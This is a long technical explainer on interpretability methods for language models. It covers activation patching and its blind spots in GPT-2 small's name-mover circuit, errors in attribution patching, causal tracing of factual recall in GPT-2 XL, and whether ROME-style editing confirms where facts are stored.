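Heads 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 have large effects under component patching, but the layers in which they act can't be identified from the residual map, because the last column is already close to 1 at the start of layer 9 and stays there.

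A restoring patch on the last token as it enters layer 9 gives the later heads clean queries. Their keys and values come from the names in the first clause, which are the same in both runs, so the heads attend to the same places as in the clean run and write almost exactly the same output. Recovery is therefore near 1 even though the patch is applied before any of these heads has acted. A patch one or two layers later includes their clean outputs directly, and recovery is again near 1. The last token's column would look just as flat if the token had received the finished answer in layer 8 and the later heads did nothing.

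The negative heads disappear for the same reason. Head 10.7 raises the odds of the wrong name over the right one about sevenfold, but it also does so in the clean run, and recovery measures the distance to the clean score.

The residual map also doesn't show the heads that detect the repetition. Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 write to the second name's own residual stream, and that column is close to 1 both before and after they do so. The map therefore shows the heads in layers 7 and 8 that move information from one token to another, but not the heads that prepare the information or use it.

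Patching a single head can also badly underestimate its contribution, because other heads may compensate. Direct logit attribution assigns 2.99 of the clean logit difference of 3.55 to head 9.9. Removing that head at the last token should therefore leave about 0.57, but the measured value in the notebook is 2.92. Other heads make up for about four fifths of the loss. Head 10.7 becomes less negative, which adds about 1 to the logit difference, and head 10.10 adds about 0.8.

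### A 2026 repeat with a different pattern

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, repeated the residual sweep on GPT-2 small with 30 prompt pairs, using the same score and again patching the state that enters each layer. The map looks quite different. The column for the indirect object is positive throughout the network, while the column for the subject is strongly negative in the early layers and fades towards the middle. The last token becomes important only at layers 10 and 11.

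The prompt pairs explain most of this. Munigety changed the names and kept the order of their roles, so both prompts in a pair are ABB or both are BAB. The TransformerLens notebook kept the first clause fixed and crossed from one pattern to the other. Nanda suggests another design, which keeps the repeated name and swaps the order in the first clause. Each design holds something different constant:

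| Pair | Names in the first clause | Repeated name | Place where it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | same | changes | changes |
| Munigety | change | changes | same |
| Nanda's suggestion | trade places | same | changes |

In Munigety's pairs, the answer is always in the same slot. A signal such as "avoid the name at token 5" is therefore identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and patching cannot detect it. The runs differ mainly in the name in the slot that the name movers read. That name stays in its own column until those heads copy it to the last token, starting at layer 9. This explains the long positive column at the indirect object and the late change at the last token.

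The negative column depends on a detail that Munigety doesn't give, namely whether the corrupted prompt contains two new names or the same two names in each other's roles. Take the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". In the embedding row, restoring a single name amounts to running the model on a mixed prompt. The expected effects below assume that the model prefers a name from the first clause that differs from the giver's, and that it favours a name in the prompt over one that is absent:

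| Restored name | Mixed prompt with new names | Expected effect | Mixed prompt with swapped names | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Mary and Dan …, Dan | positive | Mary and Mary …, Mary | positive |
| Second | Tom and John …, Dan | negative | John and John …, Mary | zero or negative |
| Third | Tom and Dan …, John | zero or negative | John and Mary …, John | near 1 |

If the corrupted prompts swapped the names, restoring the third name would recreate the notebook's experiment, and the early layers should show a recovery near 1 at that position. Munigety reports no such effect, so the corrupted prompts probably used new names, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

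Munigety attributes the negative effect at the subject to S-inhibition, but it could be explained more simply by the new names in the corrupted prompt. Neither "Mary" nor "John" occurs there, so patching in "John" raises the score for "John" in any model that tends to repeat names from the text. The effect would already appear in the embedding row, before any attention head has run. Its fading in later layers does fit the circuit, because once the early heads have marked the second slot as holding the repeated name, the name movers attend little to a "John" restored there.

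The head-level results are closer to the earlier ones. Munigety patches single heads at the last token and finds recoveries of 1.02 for head 9.9, 0.32 for 9.6, 0.11 for 10.0 and −0.54 for 10.7. None of the S-inhibition heads is among the three strongest positive heads, as expected when the position of the repeated name doesn't change. Head 9.9's recovery is similar with other wordings, at 1.07 with new places and objects and 0.96 when the sentence becomes "it was John who handed a ball to". The two maps are compatible because they follow different information through the same model. The information that moves at layers 7 and 8 is about which name the sentence repeats.

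### Why gradients estimate these cells badly

Patching every head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes about 120,000 runs. Nanda puts the saving from attribution patching, the gradient shortcut mentioned earlier, at roughly 30,000-fold. Written out, its estimate is

$$\text{estimated effect} = \left(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \nabla_h\, s,$$

where $s$ is the score and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. On the John and Mary task, Nanda found the estimates good for attention outputs, single heads and every MLP except the first, and bad for hidden states.

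One cause is layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its length. Suppose the last hidden state has two entries, the first for "John" and the second for "Mary", and the score is the second entry minus the first after normalisation. The corrupted state (1, 0) scores −1 and the clean state (0, 1) scores 1, so a real patch changes the score by 2.

Changing the length of (1, 0) doesn't change the normalised vector, so the gradient for the first entry is 0. The gradient for the second entry is 1. The patch changes the entries by −1 and +1, so the estimate is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1, half of the true effect. The estimate is more accurate for a small patch. Adding 0.1 to the second entry changes the score by 0.104, and the estimate is 0.1.

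Nanda expected the estimates to be nearly perfect close to the last layer, where the path to the logits is almost linear, but found that normalisation ruins them there. Holding the length constant when taking the gradient may fix this, and gives exactly 2 in the example. He considers this fix sound only if the model doesn't use normalisation as part of its computation.

Interactions are a second cause, because a gradient varies each piece of information in a hidden state while keeping the others fixed. If the score is the product of two entries and the patch changes both from 0 to 1, the real effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 because both gradients are 0 at (0, 0). A residual patch handles this case correctly because it restores both entries together. Nanda also expects poor estimates where an attention weight starts near 0 or 1, since the softmax is almost flat there. He is equally doubtful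 about the embedding row, because a point halfway between "John" and "Mary" doesn't correspond to any token.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the error in general terms. If $\delta$ is the change that the patch makes, the true effect minus the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{a remainder of order } \lVert\delta\rVert^3,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the patched vector. The error therefore grows faster than the patch, and no patch at a single token is larger than the swap of its whole hidden state. Zhang and Wang also found that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

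They compute the first term with one additional backward pass and add it to the estimate. In the two-entry example the correction is 1.5, so the estimate goes from 1 to 2.5 and overshoots the true value of 2. To reduce overshooting, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and correct each one. With two steps, the estimate in the example is 2.29. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Their derivation covers hidden states as well as heads and neurons. Because the remainder grows with the cube of the patch's size, hidden states are the most likely to need several steps.

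Direct measurements across models agree with Nanda's. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution patching with its own method on 100 indirect-object pairs and eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. Its method also needs just one backward pass, but treats the normalisation scale, the attention weights and parts of the MLPs as constants. It matched real patches more closely than attribution patching did, and the gap was widest for hidden states and MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patches was 0.956, against 0.006 for attribution patching. This supports the view that the nonlinear parts of the network cause the error in attribution patching. It doesn't show how much of the error is due to normalisation, because the method changes several things at once.

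Attribution patching can be inaccurate for small patches too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a fairly weak fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, for edges, which are the contributions of one component to the input of another. Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses and suggests checking the highest-scoring activations with real patches. He notes that even the poor estimates for hidden states give a rough idea of the map.

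## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL: two sites on the map

In the John and Mary sentences, the model picks one of two names in the prompt, but in factual recall the answer has to come from the model's weights. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't contain the word "Seattle", so at some layer and token the model has to get from the name of the tower to the name of the city. Meng and colleagues looked for that point in GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters), and their causal tracing maps made this kind of experiment widely known. The maps show large effects at two sites. The late site is at the last token of the prompt in the top layers, where every such map must have one. The early site is at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, and Meng and colleagues took it as a sign that the model looks up the fact there.

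### Noise instead of a second prompt

To collect prompts, the researchers had GPT-2 XL complete statements from CounterFact, a dataset of facts they had built. They kept a completion if the model named the correct answer before any other capitalised word, cut the text off just before that answer, and sampled 1,000 of the resulting prompts. GPT-2 XL gives the correct next token an average probability of 27.0% on these prompts.

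The corrupted run uses the same text as the clean run, but the experimenters add Gaussian noise to the embedding of every subject token. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. It turns "The Space Needle" into vectors that match no words and leaves the embeddings of "is in downtown" unchanged. Over ten noise samples per prompt, the average probability of the correct token falls to 8.47%.

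The total effect here is the drop in probability that the noise causes, which averages 18.6 percentage points over the 1,000 prompts. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the gain in probability from restoring that state alone.

The noise has to be strong for this to work. When Meng and colleagues used a third of the standard deviation, the total effect was so small that they could hardly distinguish the indirect effects. Uniform noise and noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings still gave usable maps, though the effects were smaller.

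### Where one clean state brings the answer back

Subjects and prompts differ in length, so the averaged map groups tokens by role, such as "last subject token" or "first token after the subject". At the last subject token, the effect peaks at layer 15, counting from 0. Restoring that one state raises the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.7 percentage points, 47% of the total effect of 18.6 points.

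An appendix to the paper gives a lower figure for the same peak, a restored probability of 15.0%. That is a gain of 6.5 points, whereas a gain of 8.7 points would bring the probability to about 17.2%. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the MLP patches described below, where it matches the reported effect, so the figure for the hidden state is probably a mistake.

The best layer varies between prompts. Choosing the best single state at the last subject token separately for each prompt gives an average probability of 19.5%, a gain of 11 points or about 59% of the total effect. Some of that increase is chance, because the maximum over 48 layers also picks up random variation.

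The effect peaks in the middle layers rather than at the embedding, which fits with most names being several tokens long. Restoring the embedding of the last subject token leaves the rest of the name noisy. A clean state from layer 15 also contains the information attention has moved from the earlier subject tokens, as in the "Nobel Peace" circuit above. But as with the two toy models that look up a capital, the map can't show whether this state already encodes "Seattle" or just the complete name "Space Needle".

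### Restoring ten layers of MLP or attention outputs

Meng and colleagues next patched MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single sublayer's output had "generally negligible effects", so they restored ten consecutive layers at once, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. The table compares the peaks with the hidden-state result.

| Restored in the noisy run | Position | Peak layer | Average gain (points) | Share of total effect |
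|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 (layers 13 to 22) | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | – | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token | 32 (layers 28 to 37) | 8.0 | 43% |

MLP outputs matter most at the early site, and attention outputs matter most at the late site. This is consistent with MLPs recalling the fact at the subject and attention later copying it to the end of the prompt.

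The MLP result alone does not establish this, because the restored outputs could carry the name in another form instead of the fact, as Nanda suspects the first MLP of GPT-2 small does.

### Freezing the MLPs

Meng and colleagues therefore tested whether a restored state still works if the MLPs can't respond to it. They call this severing the MLPs, and it goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the noisy prompt and store the output of every MLP at the last subject token.
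2. Run the noisy prompt again, restore the clean state at layer $l$ of that token, and let the rest of the model run normally. This gives the ordinary indirect effect.
3. Repeat step 2, but force the MLPs at that token to output the values stored in step 1. Attention heads can still read the restored state, but the MLPs above it no longer process it.
4. Do this for every layer and compare the two sets of effects.

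The two toy models show what the test can distinguish. Model A looks up "Paris" with an MLP at the token "France", and model B first copies "France" to the last token and looks up the capital there. Freezing the MLPs at the first token gives these recoveries:

| Restored state at "France" | Model A, normal | Model A, frozen | Model B, normal | Model B, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
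| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In model A, the clean embedding doesn't help if the layer 1 MLP is frozen and still outputs "Rome". After layer 1, the state already contains "Paris", so freezing the MLP no longer matters. In model B, freezing the MLPs at the first token has no effect because they do nothing there.

GPT-2 XL behaves like model A. States restored in the lowest layers lose their effect when the MLPs are frozen, while states from higher layers keep nearly all of it. The residual map shows only that the state carries information about the subject, but this result is evidence that MLPs in the middle layers compute something the answer depends on. They could still be computing an intermediate result, such as the tower's region, which later layers narrow down to a city.

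A frozen MLP also keeps writing the output it computed from the noisy name, which may push the model away from the right answer. Some of the lost effect could come from this interference.

Freezing the attention outputs at the last subject token produced no such change between low and high layers. This is only limited evidence against a role for attention. The earlier subject tokens stay noisy in all of these runs, so attention at the last subject token has no clean information to collect from them. The test therefore can't show how much attention contributes by assembling the name in the clean run.

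In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the MLP test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The gap between the normal and frozen runs narrows after layer 8, and they took layers 3 to 8 as the critical range. In their account, attention in the early layers gathers the subject's name at its last token, the MLPs add what the model has memorised about that subject, and attention copies the result to the end of the prompt. This account of where the model computes does not settle which layers are best to edit.

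### Single prompts and the average

The average hides exceptions in which the last subject token is not decisive, including some of Meng and colleagues' own examples. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the effect is at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly matters. For the maker of Windows Media Player, it is at "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it is mainly at "Madame". In these cases, part of the name was enough to produce the answer, or at least a good guess. For a prompt about which instrument a musician plays, no group of MLP outputs within the name is decisive, and the model seems to guess the piano from the word "performing".

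An average of 47% could mean that one state recovers about half the effect on every prompt, or nearly all of it on some and very little on others. These examples suggest considerable variation, but the average doesn't show how much.

The division between MLPs and attention is even less stable. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that many single factual prompts don't show it. In one of their examples, taken from Meng and colleagues' paper, the MLPs matter at both sites. Their own average does separate MLPs from attention, but it also has a weaker MLP effect at the late site.

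They also traced grammatical agreement in GPT-2 XL. The pattern disappeared for agreement between determiner and noun, for example whether "those lucky" continues with "guys" or "guy". For agreement between subject and verb, it partly reversed, with the strongest MLP effects at layers 30 to 35 and the strongest attention effects around layer 25.

The agreement results are weaker evidence against the account of factual recall than the individual factual prompts that don't show the split. "Those" is plural by itself, so the model doesn't need to look anything up, and an early MLP site would have been surprising. But the agreement results show that the two sites aren't a general pattern in how GPT-2 XL uses its context, and the factual prompts show that even factual recall doesn't always follow it.

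### Replacing the subject instead of adding noise

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the MLP peak depends on the noise. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal token length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", so that either prompt in a pair could serve as the corrupted version of the other. They then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time.

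Corrupting the subject with noise produces a clear peak around layer 16. Replacing the subject with another nearly eliminates that peak. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak is two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms by giving it inputs unlike anything in its training. Their evidence comes from the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give the indirect object 0.58 of their attention on average. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the heads attend to "John" in the same way, because he is now the indirect object. If noise corrupts that token, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads then gives a recovery of 1.04 with the replaced name but only 0.49 with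 noise.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it concerns attention heads in a different task. Another difference between the two methods may contribute to the gap. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji are both landmarks, so replacing one with the other preserves the information that the subject is a landmark. Noise removes that information too, so a clean MLP output can raise the probability of "Paris" partly by making any famous city more likely.

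Replacing tokens sometimes gives a sharper peak than adding noise. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave MLP peaks up to four times as sharp. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible and using noise only for prompts that have no good counterpart. They tested MLP outputs and attention heads, not hidden states, so the size of the hidden-state peak at layer 15 under token replacement is still unknown.

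### Probability and logit difference

Zhang and Nanda also compared scores, this time patching MLP outputs at every token. They added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the sum for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Adding noise to a prompt does not supply a rival answer, so the logit difference under noise used the answer to the other prompt in the pair as the rival.

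With probability as the score, patching the last subject token clearly has the largest effect. With the logit difference, its lead is small when the subject is replaced by another one, and the middle tokens have a larger total effect when the subject is corrupted with noise. This affects the claim that MLPs recall facts specifically at the last subject token, because Meng and colleagues used noise and probability.

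Measuring in probabilities sharpens the map considerably here. At the average corrupted probability of 8.47%, adding 1 to the right answer's logit, with the others unchanged, raises its probability by 11.6 points. Adding 2 raises it by 32.1 points, almost three times as much. The same distortion gives extra weight in the average over prompts to those where a patch works especially well.

### One layer or a window of layers

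Meng and colleagues restored ten MLPs at a time, so a peak at layer 17 is the combined effect of restoring the MLPs in layers 13 to 22. Zhang and Nanda also tried restoring one MLP at a time and adding up the effects over the same window. With noise corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, the peak from restoring the MLPs together was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak for single layers, at layer 15, was fairly weak.

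There are two possible explanations for why restoring a window of adjacent MLP outputs has a larger effect than restoring just one. When only one is restored, the MLPs just above it still read a mostly noisy state and write noisy outputs, which restoring a window would also replace. The MLPs may also produce a large boost together that no single one can. In either case, the effect of restoring a window is weak evidence about any individual layer.

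The score could also account for some of the gap. Suppose two MLPs each independently add 1 to the right answer's logit. In the earlier example, restoring them separately gains 11.6 points each, or 23.2 in total, but restoring them together gains 32.1, which is 1.4 times the sum even though the MLPs don't interact. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across scores, including the logit difference.

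They advise starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small. The individual effects of the MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL are small, so the window was a reasonable choice, but its peak shouldn't be read as the location of a lookup. The residual map doesn't have this problem because it restores one state at a time.

### Other models, up to 2026

Meng and colleagues also found the early site in other models, from GPT-2 Medium to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though its layers varied. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggest that these models, which have fewer layers, must gather the subject's name within a layer or two.

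A similar difference shows up between more recent model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the effects are concentrated in early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA-3 models, but in early attention in Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek's retrained versions of Qwen. The difference remained when the subjects were single tokens, so attention's role in combining the tokens of longer names doesn't fully explain it. In that test, the first word after the subject also became more important in all the models, so the last subject token may stand out partly because most names are several tokens long.

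*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) traced the Space Needle prompt in six models with the same architecture and different depths. Only the 36-layer Pythia-12B produced a usable map. The smaller models gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even without noise, so there was almost no total effect to recover. In Pythia-12B, restoring any of three subject tokens in the earlier layers brought back much of the probability. The first of these tokens comes before the name is complete, so part of the name was apparently enough, as with Mitsubishi. In the later layers, the effect came from restoring "downtown".

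*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching on attention and MLP outputs and found both sites in every language model it tested, with both sublayer types active at each. In LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model, it found only the late site. This suggests that these models don't use the underlying language model's recall route.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) keeps the noise but changes other parts of the method. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small networks instead of a single MLP. It scores patches by logit difference, selects the important layers on one set of facts, and measures their effects on another, so that chance variation that makes a layer look best in the first set doesn't also inflate its measured effect.

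In GPT-2 XL, the last subject token is the first position that can draw on the whole name, so an early site there is partly a consequence of reading from left to right. In masked diffusion models, each token can attend to the tokens on both sides, so the model could gather the name at any of its tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still finds the early site at the last subject token in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, as in the two left-to-right models in the study. In all four, MLPs account for most of the early site and attention for most of the late one. The study uses noise and windows of layers for its component patches, so Zhang and Nanda's reservations apply to it too.

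*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) replaces the subject with a mask token instead of adding noise. LLaDA-8B learned to fill in this token during training, so it has seen many inputs of this kind. The fact lookup again involves early MLPs, and attention in the first layer assembles the state that those MLPs read. The result also holds in Dream-7B.

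## Do the maps of factual recall show where facts are stored?

Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL points to the middle MLPs at the last subject token. The map measures the effect of a vector in one run, which doesn't establish that the weights of those MLPs store the fact. Even if they do, editing them may not be the best way to change it.

### Editing as a test of the map

Meng and colleagues drew this conclusion and conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. To test this, they built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one MLP.

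An MLP first turns its input into a vector of neuron activations $k$, then multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the output it adds to the residual stream. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table in which $k$ is the key for a subject and $Wk$ is the stored value. An edit takes three steps:

1. Average the activations at the last subject token over a set of short texts that end with the subject. This gives the key $k_*$.
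2. Replace the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjust the vector by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer, for example "Paris" for the Space Needle. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. The result is the value $v_*$.
3. Replace $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

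where $C$ summarises the activations that the MLP produces on ordinary text. For the key $k_*$ the new matrix returns exactly $v_*$, and the formula keeps the disturbance to other keys small.

Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in nearly every edited prompt and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects, the model still preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the last subject token and at layer 18, next to the MLP map's peak at layer 17. Meng and colleagues took these results to confirm that the map shows where the model stores facts.

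Both peaks come from averages over many facts, so they could coincide even if, for any particular fact, the layer with the largest tracing effect were no better to edit than its neighbours.

### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score,

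$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that the model became certain of the new answer. For the tracing effect, they restored windows of five MLP outputs under noise and took the largest recovery over all tokens.

If the map shows where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6. The correlation there was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then predicted the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect, or both:

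| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds 0.1 percentage points.

The 94.7% is weaker evidence that the choice of layer matters than it seems, because most of the variance that the layer explains appears to come from one layer where edits could not succeed. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. An MLP output written at the subject's token in layer 28 comes too late for any attention head to read it, so an edit there should fail for nearly every fact. Eight layers with a score of 0.98 and one with a score of 0 would give a standard deviation of 0.31, close to the value of about 0.32 implied by the error figures in the paper.

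It also means that there was little variation left for the tracing effect to explain, since almost all the other edits worked. Measures that vary more give stronger evidence. For paraphrased prompts, the layer explains only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raises this to 30.3%. When Hase and colleagues replaced ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, the layer explained 75.6% and the tracing effect added 0.2 percentage points. Tracing predicts editing success poorly in these cases too, so the lack of variation can't be the only reason.

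The result also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL, for windows of ten layers, and for tracing effects measured only at the last subject token. It held when they set clean MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them in a noisy run. They also checked the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, where the case for a storage site is strongest. For these facts, the layer explained 92.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect added 0.2 percentage points. All of these results come from short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

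### Fact forcing

Injecting a false answer is a different task from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues also tried four editing problems that are closer to causal tracing. The table gives the largest gain in explained variance from the tracing effect across four editing methods.

| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Goal | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | clean | raise a false answer | 0.2 |
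| Tracing reversal | clean | raise the answer given under noise | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | clean | lower the right answer | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | clean | raise the right answer | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | noisy | raise the right answer | 3.2 |

The result for erasure is the most surprising, because a map of where a fact is stored should help most with deleting it. Only fact forcing shows a noticeable positive relationship between tracing effect and edit success, and only with fine-tuning. Fact forcing changes the weights until the model gives the right answer despite the noise. A restoring patch does something similar with a clean MLP output, so a layer where the clean output helps should also be one where a trained output helps. Nobody needs such an edit in practice. Even here, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised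 this only to 66.6%. Hase and colleagues conclude that it is better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an MLP in the early to middle layers.

### What the result means for residual maps

The tracing effects in this study come from windows of MLP outputs, not whole hidden states, so the correlations don't directly test a residual map. A residual map would be an even less natural guide to the weights, because a high cell reflects the combined output of all the layers below it, and the model may not have looked up the fact by that point. A strong effect from an MLP window at least identifies five layers whose outputs restored the answer.

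A blank cell also doesn't reliably show that an edit will fail. The subject's column has usually faded by the upper layers, yet ROME still scored above 96% at layer 25 of GPT-J, so some head in the last three layers must read that token. An edit can work where a patch doesn't because a residual patch can only insert the vector from the clean run. ROME searches for a vector that changes the answer, and that vector can be much larger than anything the model normally writes.

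The toy models that look up capitals also show that an edit can succeed at a layer that never held the fact. In model B, which looks up the capital only at the last token, the layer 1 MLP does nothing and has a patching recovery of 0. Suppose an editor changes this MLP so that, when its input is "France", it subtracts the vector for "France" and adds the one for "Italy". Layer 2 then copies "Italy", layer 3 looks up "Rome", and the edit succeeds.

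### Why an edit can work where the fact is not

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. Information builds up gradually in the residual stream, and a strong edit in one layer can override what five or ten others have added. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable, but Hase and colleagues find this surprising because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. Both papers cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues on reordering a transformer's layers. Meng and colleagues cite it for the claim that the order hardly matters, and Hase and colleagues for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both claims could be true if layers are interchangeable only with nearby ones.

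*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* offers a more specific mechanism. An MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 small there are 3,072 neurons and 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 directions in the space of neuron activations have no effect on the MLP's output. Take one such disconnected direction $d$ along which two prompts differ by 2. Take another direction $e$, which would change the answer if it were active, but along which the prompts don't differ. Now patch only the direction $v = (d + e)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the prompts along $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

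$$\sqrt{2}\,v = d + e.$$

The $d$ part does nothing, but the $e$ part changes the answer, even though both prompts activate $e$ equally. The patch has created a signal in a pathway that the model wasn't using.

In the John and Mary task, a patch of this kind in an MLP of GPT-2 small removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but only 13.5% without the disconnected part. Patching all of that MLP's neurons slightly increased the logit difference, because a full patch transfers only differences that exist between the prompts. The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. The paper also shows that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction of this kind. It therefore predicts that such edits will work in a wide range of MLP layers, whether or not those layers contribute to recalling the fact.

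Patching whole hidden states avoids this illusion. Everything that earlier layers write at a token passes through its residual stream, and a residual patch replaces the entire vector, so it can't separate a disconnected direction from a dormant one. The illusion is a reason to doubt the edit as a check on the map, but it doesn't affect the map's measurements.

A successful edit is weak evidence for a location in other settings too. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had used probes to pick 16 heads and made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to their outputs. Under that method, the chosen heads worked clearly better than random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find at each set of heads. The chosen heads now did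 about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but random sets of 16 often did just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched this performance on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the probes. The chosen heads therefore seemed special only when the edit was weak. Truthfulness is not a stored fact, but the same reasoning applies to ROME, because it also optimises its vector and a strong enough edit can succeed in many places.

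### How many layers one fact needs

A fact may not be stored in a single MLP. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can answer a question about it. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), testing each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answers correctly. Their running example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

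The method needs two operations on the hidden states of the entity's tokens. The first, called *lock*, takes the state after layer $l$ and feeds it to every layer above in place of the state that layer would normally receive. Other tokens can still attend to the entity, but its representation stops changing. The entity needs no further processing after the earliest layer at which it can be locked and the model still answers "German".

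Unlike a residual map, this test distinguishes the two toy models. Model A no longer answers correctly when "France" is frozen at the embedding, because attention in layer 2 can't read the "Paris" that layer 1 would have added. Model B still answers correctly, because it does the lookup at the last token. If freezing works only from a late layer onward, the model needs something that earlier layers compute at the entity's tokens, but that result may not be the finished answer.

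The second operation, *isolate*, tests which of the earlier layers matter. It passes the entity's state from one chosen layer directly to the next chosen layer. The layers in between receive the state from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers for this fact. A greedy search chooses the layers. It starts from the embedding, jumps over as many layers as it can without losing the answer, and repeats this from the layer where it lands. In the Merkel example, freezing works from layer 9. A jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails, but a jump to layer 4 succeeds, and from there the search can go straight to layer 8.

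The averages over all prompts are:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer from which freezing works | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Steps in the path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |

The first three rows are consistent if layer numbering starts at 0. A path that ends at layer 4.61 then spans 5.61 layers plus the embedding, and subtracting the 0.7 skipped layers gives 5.91. Without the embedding, a fact in Llama takes about five layers of processing at the entity, and one in Qwen takes about seven. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, because two thirds of Llama's paths use every layer up to the end point.

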